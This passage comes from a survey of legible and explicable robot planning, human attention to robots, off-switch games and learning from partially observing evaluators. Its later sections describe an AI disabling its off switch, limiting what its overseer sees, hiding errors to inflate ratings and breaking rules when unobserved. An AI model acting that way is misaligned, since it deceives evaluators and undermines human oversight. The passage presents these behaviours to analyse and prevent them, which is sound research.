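A robot arm that assists a person with a motor impairment infers from their joystick movements which object they want, then helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the most efficient help looks the same for both. The user cannot tell whether the robot has understood, so they keep steering when they could let go.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the robot's help reveal its inference. Because a user's input is unpredictable, they do not plan a whole path in advance. At each moment, they compare how likely a person would be to make a given movement if they wanted the inferred object and if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. The legibility of a movement a is

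L(a) = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most similar other goal).

The robot picks the movement with the highest λ · L(a) + Q(a), where λ is the weight on legibility and Q(a) is higher the closer the movement brings the robot to the object. Unlike the 2013 score, this one does not give more weight to early moments. In fact, the robot's share of the control grows as it nears the object, if it is confident in its inference.

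In a simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a disc towards one of two neighbouring targets. Each did 15 trials, five at each of three weights. The system paused halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Condition | Weight λ | Named the inferred target correctly | Thought the robot had understood | Collaboration rating (1–10) |
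|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard help | 0 | 54% | 38% | 4.25 |
| Medium legibility | 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| High legibility | 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

Guessing between two targets would give 50% accuracy, so people could infer almost nothing about the robot's target from standard help by the halfway point. Medium legibility nearly solved this problem. The higher weight added little, and some participants found the robot too assertive. Participants knew which target they wanted, so they could have named it without reading the robot's motion if they assumed the robot had understood them. The low figures for standard help suggest that few people made that assumption unprompted.

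Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced their control effort by 27%, but the average trial took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The researchers did not pause the arm to ask about its goal because stopping it mid-movement could have been unsafe. They also did not test cases where the robot was confident but wrong, when assertive help could be harder to override.

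A person steering a robot arm has a strong reason to watch it, so the assumption of continuous watching is more reasonable here than for a delivery robot. The assumption becomes less reasonable when the method succeeds, because users who see that the robot has inferred their goal can release the joystick and let it take full control. They can then look elsewhere, but the robot still chooses its movements by the same formula and may take the longer route.

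### Legible plans from an ordinary planner

The same reasoning works for plans made of separate actions. Persiani and Hellström apply it to PDDL in a paper they wrote for a 2021 workshop, though it appeared online only in October 2026. For each possible goal, an ordinary planner finds the lowest-cost plan and the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions seen so far. The ratio of the first cost to the second measures how sensible those actions are for reaching the goal. The observer's probability for a goal is proportional to exp(ratio / τ), where a smaller τ makes the observer more decisive.

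After two moves to the right on the grid, the ratio is 6/6 = 1 for the true goal and 6/10 = 0.6 for the other. With τ = 0.1, the true goal has a probability of 0.98, the same as before, but with τ = 1 it has only 0.60. If every distance doubled, so that the robot moved right four times, the difference in extra cost would double to 8 but the ratio would still be 0.6. Only an observer who compares differences would therefore be surer of the true goal on the larger grid.

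Persiani and Hellström score a plan's legibility by a weighted average over its opening stretches, as Dragan and colleagues do with paths. In their tests on standard planning problems, greater legibility usually made plans less efficient, and legibility could be improved much less in some problems than in others. Before scoring the robot's plan, they convert it into the observer's version, which can leave out actions. The method can therefore represent an observer who never sees certain steps, if the designer knows which ones.

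### Observers who receive only signals

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes an observer who does not see the robot's actions directly. In its approach, called controlled observability planning, the observer receives signals through a sensor model of the kind introduced earlier, O(a, s′), which returns a signal for action a and resulting state s′. The observer knows which actions the robot can take, its starting state, its possible goals and how the sensor model works.

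The observer's belief is the set of states the robot could be in, with no probabilities attached. After each signal o, the observer takes every state in the old belief, considers every action possible there, and keeps the results that would have produced o:

new belief = {s′ : some action a leads from a state s in the old belief to s′, and O(a, s′) = o}.

A plan is j-legible if it achieves the true goal and the observer's final belief is compatible with at most j of the possible goals. With j = 1, the observer can identify the goal exactly.

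Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a port whose supervisor learns when a crate has been loaded or cargo has arrived, but not which crate or what cargo. Suppose the port holds only a red crate, and the next delivery will be a blue or green one. The robot has to load the red crate and take in the delivery. If it loads first, the supervisor knows that the red crate is on the ship, because there was no other. If it takes in the delivery first, the crate on the ship could be red, blue or green. Both plans contain the same actions, but loading first leaves the supervisor with one possible loading goal instead of three.

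To find such plans, the planner searches over the robot's state and the observer's belief together. It favours steps that bring the robot closer to its true goal and keep the belief away from states in which the other goals hold. The planner can also help an observer who knows the goal but not the route. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot whose observer can count its moves but not see its position. The robot can fetch either of two medical kits and chooses the nearer one, because only a few short routes fit the count, so the observer can roughly reconstruct what it did.

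This definition ignores how early the goal becomes clear. If the observer could see every square on the grid, going right first and going up first would both be 1-legible, because both end with the robot visibly at (2,4). Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the observer receives the signals only after the robot has finished. The observer therefore doesn't need to watch live, which suits a supervisor who reads a log at the end of the day but not a teammate who has to decide where to go while the robot is still moving.

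It also allows the signals to be vague but requires the observer to receive all of them in order, because each update starts from the previous belief. A port supervisor who missed the notice of the delivery would conclude from the next signal that the red crate was on the ship, even if the robot had loaded the blue one. The planner would count that supervisor as uncertain, although they were sure the red crate had been loaded.

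### Building the observer's belief into the decision

Miura and Zilberstein introduced observer-aware Markov decision processes in 2021. In these, the robot's reward depends on states, actions and what the observer believes about the robot, such as which goal it has. The modeled observer expects a robot with a given goal to usually take the best action for that goal and occasionally a worse one, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each action.

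For legibility, the robot receives a penalty at each step equal to the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty about the true goal. With the probabilities from the grid, the penalties add up to about 0.3 if the robot goes right first and 3.0 if it goes up first. The penalties continue for as long as the observer is unsure, so the reward needs no separate time weighting. Explicability needs a different reward. The observer also considers that the robot may be moving at random, and the robot tries to make this look unlikely.

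*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the approach to an observer who receives signals instead of seeing states and actions. The tests used small simulated mazes and a modelled observer, with no human participants. In one maze with three possible goals, the observer could see the robot before it arrived only when it was in a particular row. To show that its goal was on the left, the robot avoided the middle of that row and went to the leftmost visible square, then returned to that square several times before going on to the goal. When the aim was to be explicable instead, the robot went straight to the middle square, which was on a sensible route to all three goals.

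The robot's detours to the visible square make sense only if someone is looking at the row. The modelled observer receives a signal at every step, including a blank one when the robot is out of sight. It also learns from the blanks. For example, when the robot disappears from the leftmost square, the left goal becomes more likely. A person who had glanced away would not know whether they had missed the robot because it had left the row or because they had not been looking.

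Lepers and colleagues come closest to relaxing this condition. In their maze, the observer notices the robot on a visible square only with some probability. When that probability was 1, the robot took the shortest path, which included a square where the observer was certain to see it. At 0.5, it took a longer path with more visible squares, which gave it more chances to be noticed without stopping to wait.

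The probability of 0.5 could represent a poor sensor or a person who looks up half the time. Its weakness as a model of a person is that each step is independent of the last, whereas people look away for minutes at a time. In this model, the robot also knows which signals the observer has received. Lepers and colleagues consider this realistic particularly when the robot's actions fully determine the signals, because the robot can then work them out. With random sightings, it would have to detect at each step whether the person had noticed it, which a robot in the next room usually cannot do.

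## Finding out how much people watch

In their maze experiment, Lepers and colleagues set the probability that the observer noticed the robot to 0.5. A designer planning for real people has to find out what that probability is. Researchers have recorded attention to robots in the street, on operators' screens and in a hallway, and psychologists have studied for decades how people get worse at watching over time.

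### People passing a robot in the street

In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a robot that looked like a pavement delivery robot on a university campus in Sydney. Researchers controlled it remotely and had it stop at a puddle, as if it could not tell whether to go on. A pair of lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look inside could read about the problem. Over 15.5 hours at three locations, individuals or groups stepped in to help 29 times. The foot traffic implies that about 13,000 people walked past, so the robot got help about once for every 450 people.

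Yu and colleagues observed that, much of the time, most people walked past their robot without noticing it. They had expected more interest because no other mobile robots operated on the campus. They added a flag that waved, turned and pointed, but it had little effect. A two-note beep drew more glances, some from people who had been looking at their phones, but did not significantly increase help.

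Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and moved on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified. Counting the people who look at a robot would therefore overestimate how many understand it, and overestimate even more how many would intervene. If a robot on that campus had taken longer routes to look sensible to passers-by, most of them would not have noticed.

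### Operators watching several robots

People whose job is to watch still have to choose where to look. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the gaze of 12 people who each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots at work. Each robot had three camera views, so the screen showed six pictures at once. To find out what drew people's eyes from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each activity:

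attraction = share of gaze shifts that arrived during the activity / share of time the activity took up.

If a robot spent 10% of the session grasping objects and 25% of the shifts towards the robot came at those moments, grasping would score 2.5. Fine arm and gripper movements and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. If the same holds for the delivery robot, its supervisor is more likely to look up while it puts the parcel on the tray than while it drives along the corridor. A planner that gave every step the same chance of being seen would not account for this difference.

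Afterwards, participants replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained why they had left one view and moved to another. Half of them ranked what the robot was doing as the most important influence, ahead of how eye-catching the scene was. Judging from the interviews, they kept watching a robot when they could tell what it was trying to do, and their gaze drifted when they could not. One participant grew bored while a robot was stuck and looked again when it seemed to have found something.

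Legible behaviour may therefore attract some of the attention it depends on. The evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody varied the robots' readability while keeping their tasks the same. Zhou and colleagues also point out that ambiguous behaviour can attract people's gaze as they try to work out what is going on. Their participants had to talk to the robots aloud, which may have affected where they looked. One participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember".

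### Head direction, gaze and the length of a glance

A robot can often see which way a person's head points but not where their eyes are. Schreiter, Rudenko and colleagues (2024), in *Human Gaze and Head Rotation during Navigation, Exploration and Object Manipulation*, tested how well head direction indicates gaze direction. They analysed 468 minutes of recordings from 16 people who wore eye-tracking glasses while they walked and carried objects around a room with a mobile robot. The camera in the glasses turned with the head, so the position of a person's gaze in the picture showed how far their eyes had turned from straight ahead.

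An area covering 28% of the picture contained 80% of the points people looked at. Head direction therefore narrows down where someone is looking, but it may not distinguish the robot from a doorway next to it. People also looked well below the centre of the picture while they handled objects, so head direction is a worse estimate when their hands are busy. Attention to the robot stayed about constant whatever people were doing. That differs from the result on the campus, but these participants had agreed to spend a recording session in a room with a robot.

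People can also change how they watch without changing the share of time they spend watching. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people supervised a simulated car that steered and braked by itself. Each person did five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout, but their individual glances tended to get longer, though the researchers did not test this trend statistically for the first group. The car warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds, which probably limited both the share of time they looked away and the length of their glances.

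A person who looks away for 20% of a 50-second period might look away ten times for one second each, or twice for five seconds each. If the delivery robot takes three seconds to put the parcel on the tray, the person can miss the whole action only in the second case.

On the last drive, the car failed to react to a barricade and gave no warning. Of the 22 drivers whose car had worked perfectly until then, 19 intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign 50 metres before the barricade, and two hit it. The other drivers' car had regularly handed back control when it could not manage a situation. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing a system's limits keeps drivers watching and helps them intervene better.

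### How watching deteriorates

In laboratory studies published from 1948 onward, Norman Mackworth found that the longer people watch for brief, occasional signals, the fewer they detect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's studies, the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A supervisor who has to watch a robot all morning would therefore benefit more from breaks than from reminders to concentrate.

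Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory describes an observer by their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a real problem from a harmless event, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they respond. A supervisor might at first stop the robot in 84% of cases with a real problem and in 16% of harmless ones. If they become more reluctant to respond but their sensitivity stays the same, these figures might fall to 69% and 7%. If they instead stop looking 18% of the time, the first figure also falls to 69%, but the second falls only to 13%.

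The difference matters because a reluctant supervisor sees the parcel go onto the tray and lets it pass, whereas one who is not looking never learns that it happened. But observers in these experiments make so few false alarms that the two are hard to tell apart. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Later researchers argued that some of this loss came from the way it was calculated, and when one team reanalysed a large study, the apparent loss turned out to be lapses.

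Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline. In some theories, watching uses up a limited mental resource. In others, people keep comparing the value of watching with the value of doing or thinking about something else. In two studies they discuss, people who were more motivated or interested showed less decline, which supports the second view. This agrees with Sengupta and colleagues' argument that people give something up by watching.

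Having little to do also slows people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge its decisions, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. They responded more slowly after longer waits. Their eyes explored the screen less both after a long wait and late in the session, but blinking, eyelid opening and other measures differed between the two. In principle, a camera could therefore tell a supervisor who has had little to do from one whose vigilance has declined.

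According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. People also miss problems that an imperfect automated aid fails to report and follow its wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevent this. A delivery robot that always makes two trips gives its supervisor no reason to intervene, so the supervisor may well stop watching.

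### Legible motion for people who are half watching

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested whether legible motion still helps when people are busy with something else. They used room dividers to build a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Participants walked back and forth to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A slow wheeled robot always travelled in the opposite direction, so the person and the robot met head-on each time and had to get past each other.

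In the first study, 45 people each did one trial of about 80 seconds with each of five controllers, the programs that choose the robot's movements. The order varied. One controller only steered the robot toward the end of the hallway and avoided collisions. Another made the robot's destination clear, much as in the 2013 work on legibility. The other three showed which side the robot planned to pass on. The fixed-side controller used a side chosen at random in advance, and the adaptive-side controller chose the side the person seemed less likely to take. Social Momentum reinforced whichever side was already emerging from the robot's and the person's movements.

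To measure how early each encounter sorted itself out, Goyal and colleagues calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. With relative position Δp and relative velocity Δv, that distance is

|Δp + τΔv|, where τ = max(0, −Δp · Δv / |Δv|²).

They treated a conflict as resolved from the moment this distance reached 0.8 metres and stayed at or above it. For example, if the two are heading straight down the hallway on lines 0.3 metres apart, the conflict is unresolved until one of them moves over enough to leave 0.9 metres. The last two columns of the table show how many seconds before closest approach conflicts were resolved.

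| Controller | Competence rating, first study (1–9) | Conflict resolved, no distraction | Conflict resolved, distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | not tested |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | not tested |

Showing the destination did not help because people could already see which end of the hallway the robot was driving towards. They needed to know which side to take. All three controllers that showed a side resolved conflicts earlier than the other two, and people walking past the robot changed speed less. The fixed-side controller had these effects even though it ignored the side people usually preferred, so following convention cannot explain the whole benefit. Only the two controllers that adapted to the person were rated more competent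 than the non-legible one.

Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going. The ratings did not differ significantly between controllers, so they did not confirm that participants could read the robot better. The question may have been poorly suited to a hallway, since the robot's destination was obvious with every controller. Goyal and colleagues added the measure of conflict resolution afterwards, as an exploratory analysis.

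The second study had another 45 participants and used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the non-legible one. While they walked, participants listened to a passage through earbuds and answered multiple-choice questions about it on a phone. They rated the mental demand at 8.6 on average on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the undistracted participants from the first study. They also walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

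Legible motion still led to earlier resolution. At the average speeds of the distracted walkers and the robot, the times in the table correspond to gaps of roughly 3 metres with Social Momentum, 2.3 metres with the adaptive-side controller and 1 metre with the non-legible one. People also walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with the non-legible controller, but their ratings of the robot did not differ between controllers.

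Goyal and colleagues predicted that distraction would make legible motion more valuable, but their results did not support this. Social Momentum resolved conflicts earlier than the non-legible controller, by 1.35 seconds when people were not distracted and 1.54 seconds when they were. There was no statistical evidence that distraction changed any controller's effect on any measure. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the two conditions at random.

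Goyal and colleagues calculated that the robot did about a quarter of the avoiding with either legible controller in the second study, so distracted people were still reacting to it. They may have understood which side it was going to take, or just moved into the space it left. Conflict-resolution time can't show which happened, because it depends only on how the person and the robot move.

### The inattention parameter

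Goyal and colleagues represent distraction with a parameter λ in the observer model from the previous section. It is the inverse of the rate at which an intention's probability falls with its cost:

P(g | path) ∝ exp(−C(path, g) / λ),

where C(path, g) is the cost of reaching intention g given the part of the path the pedestrian has seen. A higher λ stands for less attention and flattens the belief. As λ approaches zero, the pedestrian becomes certain of the intention with the lowest cost. As it grows without limit, all intentions become equally likely.

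On the grid, with λ = 1, two moves to the right made the observer 98% sure of the true goal. The probability falls to 73% with λ = 4 and to 60% with λ = 10, and moving further right would not raise it. According to the formula, a legible move reveals less about the goal when the observer is distracted.

Goyal and colleagues expected the opposite in the hallway because a distracted person would be less able to sort out the encounter alone and a clear signal would matter more. Their experiment found no evidence of a change in either direction, but it tested the effect of a listening task, not the formula. They leave for future work how to estimate λ during an encounter and have the robot adapt to it.

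The parameter also understates how much distraction can affect an observer. It lowers the observer's confidence but never changes which goal they think is most likely. Someone who misses a step because they are reading may instead be confident about the wrong goal.

### Distracted people and absent people

Everyone in the hallway had to walk past the robot, so even those answering questions on a phone could see it coming. The robot's top speed of 0.33 metres per second probably also made it easier for them to concentrate on the questions. The study therefore doesn't cover people who have left the room. A robot can make its movements clearer to someone who is only partly watching, but not to someone who can't see it.

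A very high λ can represent a very distracted person, but it does not accurately represent an absent one. Suppose the supervisor is 90% sure that the robot will fetch coffee and then leaves the room. They are still 90% sure while away, but the formula, which leaves out prior expectations, gives a probability of 50%. When they return, they can see at once where the robot is, so a single value of λ cannot describe both their absence and their return.

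### What to record before designing

Before choosing a planner, a designer should find out who can see the robot, when they look, what they give up to watch, and what they can do about what they see. For the office delivery robot, a record of this might begin as follows.

| Person | What they can see | When they look | What watching costs | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor at a desk | Reception, but not the kitchen | Between phone calls | Interrupted work | Can stop the robot |
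| Guard with cameras | Every room | Throughout the shift | Time for other duties | Can call the supervisor |
| Colleague collecting post | Reception | A few minutes a day | A short delay | Can take the parcel first |
| Passer-by | The corridor | A few seconds, if at all | Almost nothing | None |

A floor plan shows who has a clear view, and a robot may be able to infer what the plan doesn't show from how people behave. The designer should also log when each look starts and ends and what the robot is doing then. A supervisor who looks up every other minute and one who leaves at noon may both watch for half the day, but the one who leaves misses every afternoon delivery.

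A designer can estimate how much watching disrupts a person's other work by looking at, for example, calls they cut short or tasks they finish late. An experimenter can also make participants pay for the time they spend monitoring. The designer should check whether the person can stop the robot before it finishes an action they object to. The designer can also ask whether the person thinks they are allowed to stop it, since several people on the Sydney campus left a stranded robot alone because it belonged to someone else.

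## Deciding what the robot must do even when nobody is watching

Suppose the designer's log shows that nobody watches the delivery robot after the supervisor leaves at noon. Whether the robot should still make two trips in the afternoon depends on why it was making them. The robot may have made two trips to avoid surprising the supervisor or giving them a reason to stop it. Or the supervisor may expect two trips because of a real requirement, such as keeping the parcel dry.

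Surprise and interruption stop mattering when the supervisor leaves, but the robot can still spill the coffee. The supervisor may still be surprised later, if they read the log the next morning and find that the robot made one trip instead of the two they expected.

A planner that scores only the distance from the expected plan cannot distinguish between these reasons. Suppose people expect the robot to keep to the right in the corridor and not to load a parcel next to an open cup of coffee. Driving on the left and loading the parcel next to the coffee each count as one unexpected action, so each adds the same penalty. If the designer removes the penalty for unseen steps, the robot can do both without penalty when nobody is watching.

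In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) score explicability by distance alone and assume that the robot's model is correct, so an unseen deviation does no harm in their setting. Sengupta and colleagues treat expectations as safety constraints. In their game, the outcome is worst for the supervisor when the robot carries out an unacceptable plan unobserved, because the supervisor is still responsible for the result.

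### Waste or protection

If the robot's model is right, a detour that nobody sees is wasteful. When the parcel is waterproof, making ten afternoon deliveries by separate trips uses 40 units of fuel for nobody's benefit. In one test problem from *Expectation Alignment* by Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), the robot can ride a walkway that the person doesn't know about. The longer route might make sense to an onlooker, but it has no benefit when the building is empty.

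The robot's model may also be wrong. If it leaves out spills, the robot's only sign of the danger may be that the supervisor expects two trips. The supervisor may have seen no need to mention the parcel.

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) explain how a person can leave a goal unstated. A tourist asks for a route to an art museum. They don't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They may want to see both but don't say so, because every route they can imagine includes them. A guide who knows about the metro might suggest it, which would meet the stated request but skip the sights. The tourist may also not care about the sights, in which case the metro is better.

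The same can happen in the office. Suppose the supervisor believes the robot can carry only one item and always fetches the coffee first. Every plan they can imagine then includes a state where the coffee is on the desk and the parcel is still at reception, so they would have no reason to tell the robot to keep the two apart.

### Working back from expectations to requirements

Mechergui and Sreedharan formalise what goes wrong when someone writes a reward for a robot they misunderstand. They represent an expectation as a set of states with a limit on how often the robot should visit them. For "never put the parcel next to open coffee", the frequency must be zero, and for "deliver the coffee", it must be above zero. The person chooses a reward that would produce the right behaviour in their own model of the robot. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the robot's model breaks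 an expectation.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward can work in both the robot's model and the supervisor's. Suppose a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe state. But the supervisor's expectation, that the robot will reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one, is the same in both models. The researchers therefore have the robot recover the expectations behind the reward instead of looking for a corrected reward.

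The method takes the reward and the human's model as known and assumes that the person expects an optimal policy. In the human's model, a state that no optimal policy visits might be forbidden, and a state that every optimal policy visits might be required. The lists of these states include all the real requirements, but also many states that optimal policies only happen to avoid or visit. The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that satisfies everything on both lists. If it cannot find one, it asks about the states that prevent it from doing so, for instance "do I need to avoid this?" If the person says yes, the robot treats the answer as a hard constraint. If the person says no, it removes the state from the list.

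In grids of up to 12 × 12 squares, this took an average of about 1 to 14 questions and under five minutes of computing. A simplified version of an earlier method, which infers a single reward and asks no questions, broke about 1 to 6 expectations per problem. The answers came from the simulation's own list of requirements, so these tests do not show whether people would answer correctly.

In the delivery example, this method would make the robot cautious. The supervisor's optimal plan never puts both items on one tray, so the method lists that state as possibly forbidden. The robot can satisfy the whole list by making two trips, so it never asks whether the state is actually forbidden. It will keep making two trips, at an extra cost of 4 units, even if the parcel is waterproof, because the search for a policy does not weigh the cost of a detour against the cost of a question. A designer who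 wants to save those units has to make the robot ask even when it already has a plan that satisfies the list.

Tulli and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot knows the human's model. Their robot starts with a set of possible models and collects, as candidate requirements, the states that are unavoidable in at least one of them. It then plans its questions so that it needs as few as possible to find out whether it can satisfy every real requirement. In three of their four kinds of 8 × 8 grid, it needed about 3 questions, while a robot that asked about every candidate needed nearly 12. They have not yet tested the method with people, and it relies on people recognising a requirement when asked, even if they could not have listed it in advance.

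### When a robot has reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show why a robot that is unsure what a person wants would let that person decide. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

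Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For the delivery robot, suppose making two trips is worth 0. Using the shared tray is worth 4 if the parcel is waterproof and −16 if it is not, and the robot is 90% sure that it is. Using the tray without asking is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 on average. A supervisor who knows about the parcel would allow the shared tray only if the parcel is waterproof, so asking is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average, or 1.6 more than not asking.

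In the afternoon, there is nobody to ask. The robot uses the shared tray because its expected value is 2.0, compared with 0 for two trips, even though there is a 10% chance of ruining the parcel. It would make two trips only if that chance were above 20%. Uncertainty about the supervisor's wishes therefore gives the robot a reason to ask when it can, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will respect those wishes when nobody is there to ask.

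The result also depends on the supervisor's judgement. If the supervisor stops half of the harmless deliveries, asking is worth only 1.8, and the robot does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. A robot that is certain of the action's value has a reason to wait only if it believes the person is perfectly rational.

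*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will keep deferring only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted themselves: if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. For example, a delivery robot that can read "waterproof" on the label no longer needs the supervisor's answer, although the label may be wrong.

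Sengupta and colleagues object to the assumption that the robot cares only about one person's reward. A ride-sharing company's car also serves the company, and an office robot may have several supervisors. Such a robot might have a reason to save fuel even if it knew one supervisor would object.

Asking can also be wrong when each side knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

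| Computer | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the code on version 1 without asking and asks only on version 2, the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can lead the best assistant to defer less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves in a related model that an assistant with the same goals as the person may have reason to limit what the person sees, for example if too much detail would lead them to choose badly.

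When the delivery robot asks its supervisor for permission to proceed, it should say that the parcel would travel next to open coffee. The supervisor knows what is in the parcel but needs to be told about the coffee to use that knowledge.

### Learning from people who see part of the work

A robot might instead learn what is required through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the evaluators see only part of each example. They assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. If training ignores the evaluators' limited view, it rewards behaviour for how good it looks to them.

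Let G be the true return and G_obs the return that the evaluator believes the behaviour had. The evaluator's errors are then

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the best one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better than the best policy, and evaluators overestimate it more. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the trained policy less than the best one, but the system makes this better impression by sacrificing true return. They prove that if training on what evaluators see favours the wrong policy, that policy shows at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

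In their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, which makes a failed installation look better than it is. It can also print pages of detail to show that an installation succeeded, though the evaluator would rather not read them. They compare the second case to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they have worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

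An explicable plan can be overjustification in this sense. Suppose a completed delivery is worth 100, the parcel is waterproof, and the supervisor watches throughout. The shared tray returns 90, but the supervisor fears a spill and believes it returns 70. Two trips return 86, and the supervisor estimates this correctly. Training on the supervisor's ratings teaches the robot to make two trips, which removes the supervisor's underestimate of 20 but lowers the true return by 4. If the parcel is not waterproof and the tray really does return 70, two trips are the better plan. They may also be the better plan if the true return includes the supervisor's peace of mind. A designer of explicable plans might well count that benefit, but it depends on the supervisor being there.

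Deceptive inflation is possible if the supervisor sees only the desk. The robot could combine the trips, let the coffee soak one side of the parcel, and deliver the parcel dry side up. The supervisor would see a quick delivery and believe the return was 90, when it was actually 70. Two careful trips would appear to return only 86.

Experiments with language models have produced similar behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, found that agents rewarded only for outcomes learned to break rules out of sight, and that checking the full record during training sharply reduced this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) warns that a strongly reward-seeking model might keep its promises merely because it infers that honesty is being graded. Similarly, a planner that drops every expectation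 when nobody is looking would keep the parcel dry only because someone was watching.

One remedy is to account for what the evaluator believed. In four simulated tests by Lang and colleagues, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those three successes to luck. In the remaining test, different rewards would have produced identical feedback, so no learning method could have told them apart without further assumptions. A supervisor who sees only the desk presents the same problem, because they give a dry parcel the same rating whether it travelled alone or next to the coffee.

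Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it unrealistic that people hold beliefs about entire sequences of states, so they model beliefs about a few features instead. Their example is a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball, their approval becomes evidence that grasping is good. The ambiguity about what the evaluators value disappears if their beliefs across everything they are shown cover all the combinations of features that can occur. This work is theoretical, and accurately modeling the beliefs remains the main difficulty.

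Another remedy is to collect ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers. When evaluators rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the advice became less useful. Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rated the advice narrowed the gap between satisfaction and usefulness. The office robot's supervisor would similarly open the parcel before rating the delivery. This would catch spills, but a risky trip that ended well would still get a good rating.

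### Constraints that always hold

These results support a practical rule: put requirements into the planner as constraints that hold at every step, and let only the communicative part of the behaviour depend on being seen. The planner then minimises

cost(π) + w · Σₜ vₜ · dₜ,

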